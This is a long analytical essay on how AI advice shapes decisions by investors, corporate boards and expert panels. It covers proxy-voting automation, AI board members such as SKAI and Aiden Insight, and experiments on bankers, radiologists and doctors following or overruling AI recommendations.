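A large investor may own shares in several thousand companies, each of which asks shareholders to vote every year on directors, executive pay and other proposals. Voting on ten items at each of 3,000 meetings would take 5,000 hours at ten minutes per item, or roughly a year's work for three people. Most meetings fall within a few months in spring. Many investors therefore pay a proxy adviser, usually Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) or Glass Lewis.

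The investor first chooses either the adviser's standard voting policy or a custom one. The adviser then applies the policy to each item and recommends a vote. Its software can also fill in the investor's ballot and submit it unless someone changes it before the deadline. In Baum and Laux's terms, the person is a switch and not a gate, because the vote goes ahead if nobody does anything.

Critics call it "robovoting" when investors automatically follow a proxy adviser's recommendations. Paul Rose, an American law professor, counted 114 institutional investors, together managing more than $5 trillion, that voted almost exactly as ISS or Glass Lewis recommended in 2020. His count doesn't show how many people read the recommendations. An investor who had chosen the policy with care would also match it nearly every time, and most items are so uncontroversial that almost any two careful readers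 would agree on them. A better test is whether investors change their votes after a company publishes a correction to a mistaken recommendation. If a vote doesn't change, either nobody looked at the correction or somebody considered it and rejected it.

Since 2003, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required investment advisers to vote their clients' shares in the clients' best interest. In 2004, SEC staff indicated in letters that an adviser with a conflict of interest could address it by following an independent proxy firm's recommendations. This made following the recommendations safer for advisers than departing from them. The staff withdrew the letters in 2018.

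In 2019, the SEC issued guidance that investment advisers remain fiduciaries when they use a proxy firm, and should check that the firm is competent and has accurate information. In 2020, it addressed automatic voting, telling advisers to consider what they would do if a company released new information after the software had filled in the ballot but before the deadline.

The SEC also tried to regulate the proxy firms directly, by treating their advice as vote solicitation. It partly reversed those rules in 2022, and in 2025 a federal appeals court held that the advice was not solicitation, so the rules for proxy firms have been less durable than investors' duty when they vote.

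### Replacing the proxy adviser with AI

In January 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that JPMorgan's asset-management business would stop using proxy advisers for its American votes. It planned instead to use Proxy IQ, an in-house AI system that would gather data from more than 3,000 company meetings and give recommendations to its portfolio managers. Glass Lewis had announced a few months earlier that it would end its standard voting recommendations by 2027 and move clients to their own voting policies.

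JPMorgan says Proxy IQ advises and people decide, but a portfolio manager with hundreds of ballots may treat its recommendations much as others treated those of proxy advisers. To support its claim, the firm could publish how often its managers depart from the system's recommendations on contested items. It could also say what happens to a ballot nobody opens, which would show whether votes need a manager's approval or are cast unless a manager intervenes.

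Moving the advice in-house makes it harder for outsiders to check. ISS and Glass Lewis publish their policies, and companies often learn of their recommendations in time to respond. American funds must disclose how they voted, but those disclosures don't include what an internal system suggested or why. A company might never find out that it lost a vote because the system misread its accounts.

Separate in-house systems could, however, limit the damage from any one adviser's mistake, unless they all ran on the same few language models.

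### Pipelines run by agents

In *TradingAgents* (2024), Yijia Xiao and colleagues describe software that copies the whole procedure of an investment firm using AI agents, which are language models with tools and an assigned job. Analyst agents study a company's accounts, the news, the mood on social media and the share price. Two researcher agents then argue for and against buying, and a trader agent proposes a trade. Agents with different attitudes to risk discuss the proposal, and a fund-manager agent approves or rejects it.

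No person has to act before the simulated trade, even though the setup resembles a committee with a separate approver. Language models play all the parts, so the agents may also miss the same errors. Suppose 20 per cent of the trader's proposals are bad. An approver that caught 80 per cent of the bad ones would let through 4 in every 100 proposals. If it shared so many of the trader's errors that it caught only 20 per cent, it would let through 16, and the minutes would look just as thorough.

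Xiao and colleagues reported higher returns than simple trading rules, but they tested the system on a few months of past prices for a few large technology companies. The model's training data may have covered those months. The test therefore shows that such a pipeline can run, but gives little reason to trust it with a pension fund's money. Pishehvar's program for private investors requires a person to confirm each trade as the last step. A fund could let its committee keep the final say in the same way, but the committee might find it harder to reject a proposal that several agents had already debated and approved.

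### Aiden Insight, an observer at IHC

International Holding Company (IHC), a large investment group in Abu Dhabi, announced in February 2024 that an AI system called Aiden Insight would attend its board meetings as a non-voting observer (IHC, 2024). G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, was developing the system with Microsoft. Aiden Insight's listed tasks were analysing data, assessing risks, supporting strategic planning, following innovation and monitoring ethics and compliance.

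That November, in an account of the board's third-quarter meeting, IHC (2024) published what Aiden had recommended:

- Set up a task force to collect money that customers owed.
- Document transactions more thoroughly, especially large acquisitions.
- Use AI more in the legal, personnel, procurement and finance departments.
- Invest in fast-growing sectors such as property and technology, and restructure weak subsidiaries.
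- Go ahead with buying back 1.8 billion dirhams of the company's shares, as part of a 5-billion-dirham programme.
- Refinance expensive debt.

Most of this is advice that a competent consultant might give to any large group, and the buyback was part of a wider programme. The announcement doesn't record which recommendations the board adopted, changed or rejected, or what the directors thought before hearing them, so it can't show whether Aiden changed a decision. IHC's chief executive said Aiden was helping to shape the company's finances, but IHC had an interest in presenting its project as a success.

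Aiden's advice to use more AI deserves particular care because its maker, G42, sells AI. IHC's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, also chairs G42. The recommendation may still have been sound, but a human adviser with the same connection would have to declare it. Aiden's advice can favour its maker's products even though Aiden has no vote, contrary to IHC's claim that the lack of a vote "ensures objectivity". The arrangement does leave every decision with directors whom the shareholders can hold responsible.

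### SKAI, a member at Samruk-Kazyna

Samruk-Kazyna holds the Kazakh state's stakes in oil, uranium, railways and other industries. Its assets were worth $88 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *Kazakhstan appoints ex-Astana mayor to head sovereign wealth fund after corruption arrests*. The government is its only shareholder, and the prime minister chairs its board.

On 26 September 2025, an AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) joined the board of the Kazakh fund Samruk-Kazyna. A few days later, the fund presented it to Kazakhstan's president as an independent digital member with voting rights. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes a system based on Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model. It analyses laws, internal rules and the board's decisions since 2008, and runs on a closed network at Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. Nurlan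 Zhakupov, then the fund's chief executive, said that technology and people were "starting to make decisions together".

At its first meeting, SKAI reported how much the fund's companies had bought from domestic producers, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). Purchases had risen by 75 per cent in a year, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge, under 7,227 contracts with 497 producers. The previous year's figures were 414 contracts with 516 producers. That would mean fewer contracts than producers, so at least one number is probably wrong. The mistake may have come from SKAI, the data it received or whoever wrote the announcement. The announcement doesn't mention any vote by SKAI.

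The *Board of Directors and its Committees* section of Samruk-Kazyna's annual report records that SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held after its election. The only reason given for absences is that members missed meetings "for objective reasons", which does little to explain why software would miss one. The board decides by simple majority, but the report gives no breakdown of any vote.

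The most specific public account of how SKAI voted came from the fund's managing director for digitalisation, at a government briefing in January 2026. BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) quotes him as saying that each meeting had between three and seven items, and that SKAI wrote an opinion on each and voted accordingly. He said SKAI voted in favour of practically all of them, as did the other members. Neither his account nor the annual report identifies an item on which SKAI dissented or decided the result.

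SKAI might have voted with everyone else because the proposals were good, because they were routine, or because it approves whatever management proposes. The government says that SKAI's accuracy and independence reduce the influence of human factors, but SKAI was trained on the same board's past decisions. Like METHAD, the ethics program trained on ethicists' verdicts, it could do well by copying the people it was meant to improve on. SKAI also depends on the state. BAQ.KZ reports that a government ministry owns the underlying model, and the government is the shareholder of the fund that SKAI helps to direct.

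The fund could test SKAI without putting money at risk. It could give SKAI old proposals that later failed, with the dates and outcomes removed, or current papers with a planted error. It could also ask about the same proposal twice, once with management in favour and once with management against. If SKAI agreed with management both times, its vote would add nothing.

### When one AI vote decides

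Between 26 September and 20 December 2025, the board had six people and SKAI. With seven votes and a simple majority, SKAI's vote decides the result only if the six people split three to three. If each of them votes yes with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of this is:

20 × *p*³ × (1 − *p*)³

The 20 is the number of ways three of the six can vote yes. When *p* is one half, SKAI decides 31 per cent of the votes. When *p* is 0.9, which is more realistic for a board that usually approves management's proposals, it decides 1.5 per cent. The official's account implies that SKAI voted on between 18 and 42 items at its six meetings. At 1.5 per cent, the expected number of decisive votes is between 0.3 and 0.6. If the others voted in favour almost every time, as he said, SKAI probably decided none of the items.

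A seventh person, Yerbolat Dossayev, joined the board on 20 December 2025 but took part in none of the year's three remaining meetings, so at most six people voted beside SKAI at any meeting that year. If seven people vote and split four to three in favour of a proposal, SKAI can tie the vote by opposing it, which decides the result if a tied proposal fails. The table is based on that assumption and also shows what happens if one director always votes as SKAI does.

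| Who votes beside SKAI | When SKAI is decisive | Each yes has probability 0.5 | Each yes has probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six people | They split 3–3 | 31% | 1.5% |
| Seven people | They split 4–3 in favour | 27% | 2.3% |
| Six people, one of whom always copies SKAI | The other five split 3–2 either way | 63% | 8.1% |

One director who always follows SKAI therefore increases its influence more than fivefold on a board that usually approves proposals. SKAI gives an opinion on every item, and if directors read it before they vote, it could persuade several of them. Its own vote would then hardly matter. Aiden has no vote but could still be more influential than SKAI if IHC's directors gave its opinions more attention. To find out how much the AI influences its directors, either board could adopt panel-first order, in which directors record their own judgments before they see the AI's.

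Assuming that directors vote independently can overstate or understate the chance of an even split. Directors who discuss a proposal and read the same papers tend to end up on the same side, which makes an even split rarer. But disagreement may also cluster in a few difficult cases, which makes one more common. Suppose each human director votes yes with probability 0.99 on nine items out of ten and with probability 0.5 on the tenth. If they voted independently at the average rate of about 0.94 on every item, SKAI would have the deciding vote 0.3 per cent of the time. In this example it has the deciding vote 3.1 per cent of the time, nearly always on the difficult items, which are likely to be the decisions that matter most.

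Even when SKAI casts the deciding vote, it may not change what the board would have done without it. If the six people on the board split evenly and a tie means failure, they would have rejected the proposal anyway, so SKAI changes the result only by voting yes. If the chairman, who is the prime minister, breaks ties instead, SKAI changes the result only by voting against him.

### Laws that reserve the seat for a person

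Many company laws don't allow an AI system to be a director. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, every director must be a natural person, meaning a human being, not a company. Germany requires the same of members of a company's management and supervisory boards. British law requires at least one director to be a natural person and lets companies fill other seats, but software can't fill them because it isn't a legal person. These rules put the accountability argument into practice, because a court can disqualify a human director or order her to pay damages.

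Kazakhstan has such a rule too. Article 54(1) of its law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons on a board of directors. When an association of minority shareholders asked for the legal basis of SKAI's appointment, Samruk-Kazyna pointed to a separate law on the fund, whose Article 8(1) says that the board consists of a chairperson and members elected by the sole shareholder. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, explains that this may not be enough, because Article 8(1) settles who elects the directors but not who is eligible. The law on the fund has no eligibility rule of its own, and it says that the general company law applies wherever it doesn't provide otherwise.

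The financial regulator agreed with the shareholders. TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* quotes the regulator's reply, which the association published in January 2026. The regulator said that the natural-person rule was mandatory and applied to every joint-stock company, whoever owned it. It added that an independent director needs professional judgement and bears personal and fiduciary responsibility, and that the fund's governance code had no rules on using AI. The association had also asked the prosecutor general for an opinion.

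Someone could challenge a decision in which SKAI took part. Ospanov, a lawyer in Kazakhstan, points to absentee voting, in which members send in ballots without meeting. The company law forbids directors to delegate their duties, and SKAI can't sign a ballot, so a person has to act on its behalf. Even if that person only passes on SKAI's vote, a court might call that delegation. If SKAI's ballot doesn't count, the board may have fewer valid votes than it thought. Samruk-Kazyna held most of its board meetings in 2025 (16 of 21) by absentee voting.

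Under the provisions Ospanov describes, a director can challenge a decision if they were absent or voted against it, and a shareholder can challenge a decision that harmed their own or the company's rights or interests. The fund's only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI. An investor who bought the fund's bonds or entered a joint venture with it would have no right to challenge a decision under them, but could still lose money if the decision became invalid. Ospanov advises such investors to ask for a written promise of compensation.

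Official descriptions of SKAI have varied. The fund told Kazakhstan's stock exchange that it had elected SKAI as an independent director, but the four independent directors among the eight members listed in Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* are all human. When Dossayev left the board in March 2026, the state news agency, Kazinform (2026), counted six remaining members, all people, and did not include SKAI.

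In a draft prospectus for a planned Hong Kong share listing by the fund's railway company, the section *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* calls SKAI "an additional member on a pilot basis". The pilot is meant to improve transparency and the quality of decisions. The wording makes the seat sound provisional, but it doesn't specify whether the pilot has an end date, how it will be judged or whether SKAI's vote counts towards a majority. The railway company itself follows the stricter rule that only individuals may serve on its board and that they may not delegate their duties, according to *Summary of the Constitution of the Company* in the same draft.

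In November 2026, the authorities arrested Zhakupov and the head of the railway company and charged them with corruption. Reuters could not reach either man or their representatives for comment. Zhakupov had sat on the board with SKAI, but the charges don't show that SKAI missed anything. The alleged conduct may never have come before the board, and software that analyses management's papers would have little chance of detecting anything they omit.

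On 1 December, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev criticised ineffective boards of directors at the fund and gave the government one month to prepare a package of reforms (Kemelova, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*). If the government wants to keep SKAI, it could ask parliament for an exception to the natural-person rule or make SKAI an observer, like Aiden. Observer status would remove the legal problem and, by the arithmetic above, reduce SKAI's influence very little.

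## Experiments with experts who can overrule an AI

Nobody outside IHC or Samruk-Kazyna can tell what their directors would have decided without an AI system. In an experiment, researchers can measure how an AI's advice changes experts' decisions by asking them to judge the same case before and after seeing it, or by giving it to only some of them. One such experiment, at a German savings bank, also followed the advice to the customers who received it.

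### Bankers with the final say over loan advice

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans. They used past loans from an online platform where private investors lend to strangers, and they knew which borrowers had defaulted. They trained a neural network on about 1.06 million of these loans to predict default from seven facts about each loan, such as its size, its interest rate and the borrower's income. The network was right for 73 per cent of the loans that were not in its training data.

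In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans, drawn at random from a set of 24. They rated each loan's risk of default on a seven-level scale and recommended whether to invest. Then they saw the network's risk rating and could revise both answers. The researchers withheld the network's recommendation so that bankers couldn't copy it. Bankers could earn ten euros for a correct recommendation.

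The bankers moved towards the AI's ratings after seeing them, but kept some of their own views. Their final recommendations differed from the AI's for 30 per cent of the loans. On average, the bankers' recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not lower the quality of the advice.

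The figures support a slightly weaker conclusion. When two yes-or-no recommendations differ, one of them must be right. A 3-point deficit over 30 disagreements in every 100 loans therefore means that the bankers were right in about 13.5 of those disagreements and the AI in 16.5. That is 45 per cent for the bankers, slightly less than the half they needed to match the AI. With only 27 bankers, their true effect could plausibly be anything from 8 points worse to 2 points better. They probably did little harm, but there is no sign that they improved the advice.

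The bankers also had little chance to improve on the network, because they saw the same seven facts and spent only about 30 seconds on each of their 20 judgements. A loan officer who has met a borrower might know that the borrower's employer is about to close, which no model could learn from those seven facts. The result is therefore better evidence about experts who review an AI's work quickly, with no information of their own, than about lending in general.

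### Why customers followed the banker

In the second stage, research assistants approached customers at two of the bank's branches in October and November 2021. The analysis covers 130 of them. Each customer had 100 euros to invest in each of ten loans, made a first decision on every loan, received advice and then decided again. At least one customer in ten would receive the actual outcome of one of these decisions.

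The researchers randomly assigned the customers to three groups. They told the first group of 45 that the advice came from an AI, and the second group of 42 that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI. The remaining 43 received the same advice as the second group but were told only about the banker. The advice given to these last two groups was the most common answer among the bankers in the first stage, not the answer of a single banker.

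The AI and the bankers gave identical advice on four of the ten loans. On those four, customers' final decisions matched the advice 79 per cent of the time when the customers believed a banker had worked on it with the AI, and 68 per cent of the time when they believed it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, the gap was 15.5 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for differences in the advice and between the customers.

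Customers who heard only about the banker followed the advice about as often as those who heard about both the banker and the AI, so they don't seem to have been attracted by the idea that the two together would be more accurate than an AI alone. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers told customers how accurate the AI was, but not how accurate the banker was on her own. The banker's involvement added 21 points for riskier loans and 9 for safer ones, though the smaller increase could be due to chance.

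Yang and colleagues looked for the reason in a 2024 online experiment, with 87 participants in the analysis. This time both groups received identical advice and read that their adviser was right about 70 per cent of the time. Participants still followed the banker with an AI more often than the AI alone (71 per cent against 65, or a 7-point difference after adjustments). Their earlier guesses about each adviser's accuracy did not explain the gap. Emotional trust, roughly how comfortable someone feels relying on an adviser, explained part of it, but only among people who were unsure of their own decisions. Psychologists call the banker's involvement here a *peripheral cue*, meaning that it persuades people without giving them any information about the quality of the advice.

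The evidence that a banker makes people more likely to follow advice is stronger than the evidence about why. The researchers measured trust with two questions at the end of the session, and having just followed an adviser might have led people to report more trust. Customers who couldn't judge a loan may also have had good reason to trust a banker, since a banker can lose her job over bad advice.

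In this experiment, the extra persuasion helped the customers because the advice was right for seven of the ten loans. Yang and colleagues report that payoffs were 45 per cent higher with the banker's involvement. They calculated this on a logarithmic scale, where avoiding a near-total loss counts for much more than earning extra interest, so it does not mean that customers ended up with 45 per cent more money.

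If the advice had been worse, the same effect would have led customers to worse decisions. Suppose mentioning a banker makes customers follow the advice in 15 more decisions out of every 100, whether or not it is right. If the advice is right 70 per cent of the time, they make 10.5 better decisions and 4.5 worse ones, but if it is right only 30 per cent of the time, they make 4.5 better decisions and 10.5 worse ones.

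Customers also couldn't see how the banker had reached her answer. A banker who approved the AI's advice without reading it would probably have reassured them just as much, though the experiment did not test this. A bank that advertises human review should therefore say what the reviewer does, for instance how many of the AI's recommendations she changed last year, because otherwise her final say may serve mainly to help sell the service.

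### Better than people, worse than the better of the two

The AI was at least as accurate on its own in the bankers' experiment, which is typical of earlier research. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision.

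Vaccaro and colleagues compared these different tasks using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23. If accuracy had been the only concern, leaving the task to the better of the two would have been the better choice on average.

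The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI did, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In one set of experiments they discuss, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI's help. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with help, so they would have done better by always agreeing with the AI.

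Tasks where people chose between fixed options showed a loss of 0.27. Tasks where they created something, such as a text or a picture, showed a gain of 0.19, though this could be due to chance. A panel might therefore benefit more from an AI that drafts its recommendation than from one that suggests how to vote.

Most of the AI systems in these experiments were older kinds, which classify or predict. The same team has since repeated the review for generative AI, which writes text or makes images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35.

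The second figure is less reliable, because only 171 of the results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each step, which they call a sanity check. Still, the two reviews found closely similar results using different methods and studies, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of either one.

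In the newer review, results were also better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is consistent with giving a panel the parts it judges best, but those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways too.

### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

An expert may accept wrong advice or reject correct advice, and an average can hide these opposite mistakes. A third mistake, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls an omission error, is harder to notice. It occurs when someone fails to act because the AI did not prompt her to. For example, a doctor might overlook a very sick patient because the software had not flagged him.

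Whether a doctor makes more errors by rejecting good advice or by accepting bad advice depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose she rejects 10 per cent of right suggestions and accepts 60 per cent of wrong ones, and every question has a yes-or-no answer. If the AI is right in 75 cases out of 100, she makes 7.5 errors by rejecting good advice and 15 by accepting bad advice. If the AI is right in 90, she makes 9 errors by rejecting good advice and 6 by accepting bad advice.

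Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, seem to have found doctors accepting too little of an AI's advice. They gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases, and let some of them use a language model as well as their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have asked it poor questions, so the gap may not come entirely from rejecting good answers. The result still illustrates the warning by Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, that an accurate model does not by itself make doctors reason more accurately.

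In the trial by Everett and colleagues, a more deliberate workflow narrowed a similar gap. The AI alone scored 90 per cent and doctors with conventional resources scored 75, while doctors who worked with the AI scored 85 or 82, depending on who went first. Neither 85 nor 82 differed significantly from the AI's score.

Other experiments measure how often people accept wrong advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the drop was smaller, from 82 per cent to 45.5 per cent. The comparison doesn't show how well they would have read the same scans with no suggestion.

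*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that compared advice with no advice. Wrong advice made them less accurate than they were on their own, while correct advice reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as likely. This presumably refers to odds, because a probability above 10 per cent can't grow tenfold. If so, someone who is right half the time alone would be right 91 per cent of the time with correct advice.

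It is less clear whether doctors accept advice this readily in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers tried to tell which notes came from doctors who had a chatbot's help. They did little better than chance, and took this as compelling evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot. However, the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, or had copied suggestions that matched what they would have written anyway.

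### Explanations, feedback and training

If experts accept wrong advice because they can't see what is wrong with it, an explanation might help. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who had nearly 14 years' experience on average. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. The researchers randomly gave them either no help or one of three versions of advice from GPT-4.

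| What the radiologist saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over radiologists without AI | How often radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood, with short reasons | 65% for the first | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% for the first |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

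The list of five did surprisingly badly. Doctors normally draw up such lists to avoid settling on an answer too early, but the radiologists usually gave GPT-4's first choice even when it was wrong. Perhaps the four alternatives made the first choice look more carefully considered. Or the cases in which this version failed may have been hard enough that radiologists would have made the same mistake alone. The last column also rests on very few cases, because each version of the advice was wrong for only four to seven of the 20 patients. Where that column gives a range, the lower figure is for wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation and the higher figure is for those with an incorrect one.

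Radiologists did best with the version of GPT-4 that gave step-by-step reasoning, but that version was also right more often, so they had better advice to follow. One analysis that accounted for the accuracy of the advice still favoured this version. Another, limited to cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong, found no significant benefit. The experiment gives some support to panels that want reasons from their AI, but it doesn't establish that reading those reasons helps people catch the AI's mistakes.

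Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of earlier experiments found no significant benefit from explanations. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same studies and suggest that most participants had no chance to learn how often the AI's explanations led to the right answer, which made the explanations hard to judge. The typical study had one session, 30 cases and no practice. Only ten of the 74 papers included a condition in which participants found out whether each answer was right.

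When explanations were combined with this kind of feedback, the score was 0.30 above the better of the person and the AI, compared with 0.31 below for explanations without feedback. The difference is large, but only 24 results combined the two, and their true value could be zero or slightly negative. No study had varied only the feedback, so Berger and colleagues ask for experiments that do so before anyone claims that feedback causes the improvement.

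Real panels often wait a long time for feedback. A loan can take years to default, and an ethics committee may never learn whether its advice was right. An investment committee could instead practise on old proposals with known outcomes, seeing the AI's advice and then the result within a minute. The proposals would have to date from after the system's training.

Hospitals could also train doctors to use AI more critically. Two recent trials cannot show what this training achieves, because every participant had received it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares doctors who receive wrong recommendations with doctors who receive only correct ones. Its registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* studied 60 doctors.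 To measure the value of training, researchers would need to withhold it from half the doctors and plant the same errors in the AI advice both groups receive.

Researchers have tested showing the advice later more directly than any other remedy, and the results conflict. Physicians who diagnosed before seeing the advice did best in one experiment, but the order made little difference to overall scores in the trial by Everett and colleagues. Researchers can also avoid the problem by combining independent answers with a formula, as *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* did with diagnoses from doctors and language models. Nobody then has the final say in the usual sense.

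### When the patient knows that they disagree

The savings bank's customers received one piece of advice and never learned whether the banker and the AI had disagreed, but a patient sitting with her doctor may well find out. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports on a British project that staged such consultations. Experienced clinicians from the National Health Service met actors playing patients and had to decide, for example, whether to move someone with diabetes to insulin or whether to advise a pregnant woman to have a caesarean. The AI was a convincing imitation, which let the team try six roles for it, from presenting information to recommending a treatment. Each clinician held three consultations, with three of these roles chosen at random.

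Both the clinicians and the actors worried about what would happen when the clinician and the AI disagreed, and they all expected the clinician to be liable whatever she did.

A panel of patients who reviewed the project's scenarios beforehand accepted that the clinician had the final decision. But if she disagreed with the AI, they would not know which to believe and expected to lose some confidence in her. They also wondered why she had an AI if she was not going to follow it. In a scenario where the patient came to harm, they thought people would blame the clinician, especially if she had rejected the AI's suggestion.

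These reactions suggest a limit to the savings-bank result. A human adviser reassured customers who believed that she and the AI had worked together, but she may be less reassuring if she contradicts it, which is when her right to override matters most. No experiment here measured both effects in the same people. Actors and panel members were also imagining how they would feel, and a frightened patient who has known her doctor for ten years might react differently.

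Clinicians may avoid disagreeing with an AI because they fear being blamed. Suppose a doctor thinks insulin is slightly better for her patient, but the AI recommends tablets. If she chooses insulin and the patient has a bad reaction, she will have to explain why she ignored the AI, whereas choosing tablets gives her an excuse. She might then choose the treatment she believes is worse, even after checking the AI's advice carefully. An experiment that only counts how often doctors follow wrong advice would record this as automation bias. But better explanations or more training would not change her choice, because she needs to know that the hospital will support a reasonable override.

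Lawton and colleagues warn that a clinician placed at the end of the process can become a "liability sink", much like a moral crumple zone. They also question whether an AI should recommend a treatment at all, since presenting relevant information may support a clinician better. Presenting only information would also give a patient less reason to think that her doctor had overruled the computer. But the information can still influence the decision, and that influence would be harder to see.

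### The first day and the five-hundredth case

Most experiments measure how experts use an AI that is new to them. The bankers saw the AI's ratings for ten loans. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 doctors diagnosed the same 40 cases twice in one day, first alone and then with a model's help. Any improvement could come partly from seeing each case a second time.

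Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, explain why such results may not last. Doctors may come to trust a system too much, tire of its alerts and ignore them, or gradually learn when it is reliable. Of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed, only 51 took any account of such changes.

They define four effects, which a made-up example can illustrate. Suppose we could see how the same group of doctors would do on their 500th case after four different histories:

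| The doctors' history | Correct diagnoses on the 500th case |
|---|---|
| They have never had the AI | 75% |
| They have the AI for the first time on this case | 83% |
| They have had the AI on every case, including this one | 78% |
| They had the AI on every earlier case but not on this one | 70% |

The *immediate effect* compares doctors who have just received the AI with doctors who have never had it, and here it is a gain of 8 points. The *habituation effect* compares doctors who are used to the AI with doctors who have just received it, and here it is a loss of 5. The *global effect* is the sum of the two, a gain of 3 points, which is what the hospital would get from using the AI all the time. The *skilling effect* compares doctors who have just lost the AI with doctors who never had it. Here it is a loss of 5 points, because the doctors have forgotten some of what they knew.

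A one-day trial would show the 8-point gain but not the rest. A longer trial can also mislead if it gives each doctor the AI on a random selection of cases. Using the AI changes how she works, so her cases without it no longer show how well she would do if she had never used it. If the AI changed these doctors as much as constant use would, the trial would compare 78 per cent with 70 and again show a gain of 8 points, when the true benefit is 3.

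To separate the effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some doctors the AI throughout the trial, giving others no AI, and having the rest start or stop using it at different times. This design takes more doctors than a simple comparison would, and it assumes that the AI does not change during the trial, although vendors often update their products. The paper is also theoretical, so its simulations show that habituation can distort a trial but not how large the effect is in any real hospital, or whether it is usually harmful. In three of the older studies that Berger and colleagues examined case by case, people learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had useful signals to learn from.

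How quickly this happens depends on how often a panel uses the system. The median American ethics service handles three consultations a year, so it would take ten years to see as many cases as a participant in a typical experiment does. A busy hospital panel could see that many in a few weeks, and its members' first reactions to the system would soon be a poor guide to their current behavior.

### Old models, written cases and people working alone

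The AI systems in these experiments are also older than those a panel would buy today. The savings bank's network dates from 2021, and the radiologists used GPT-4. At least one recent trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but people may find the remaining ones harder to spot, because the model's explanations are more convincing and people have grown used to it being right. The older experiments can't show whether the reduction in mistakes matters more than the added difficulty of spotting them.

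Most trials also use short written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that this differs from a consultation, where the doctor is still gathering information and forming ideas when the AI makes a suggestion. Written cases are closer to the work of a panel than to that of a doctor at the bedside, since many panels decide from a file. But someone has already chosen what goes into the file, and participants can't ask the patient what is missing.

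The larger difference is that nearly all these experts worked alone. Suppose five panel members each have a 30 per cent chance of accepting a particular wrong suggestion, about the rate among radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning. If they decide independently and vote, a majority accepts it 16 per cent of the time. If each member has a 70 per cent chance of accepting it, as some radiologists did with the list of five, a majority accepts it 84 per cent of the time. Voting therefore makes the mistake less likely only if members would usually catch it on their own, and more likely if they would usually miss it.

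In practice, the members would read the same suggestion with the same persuasive reasons, so they would tend to make the same mistakes and the vote would help less. During discussion, one member who notices the error might convince the other four, or she might see that nobody else objects and assume she has misunderstood something.

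## Studies of AI suggestions put before medical panels

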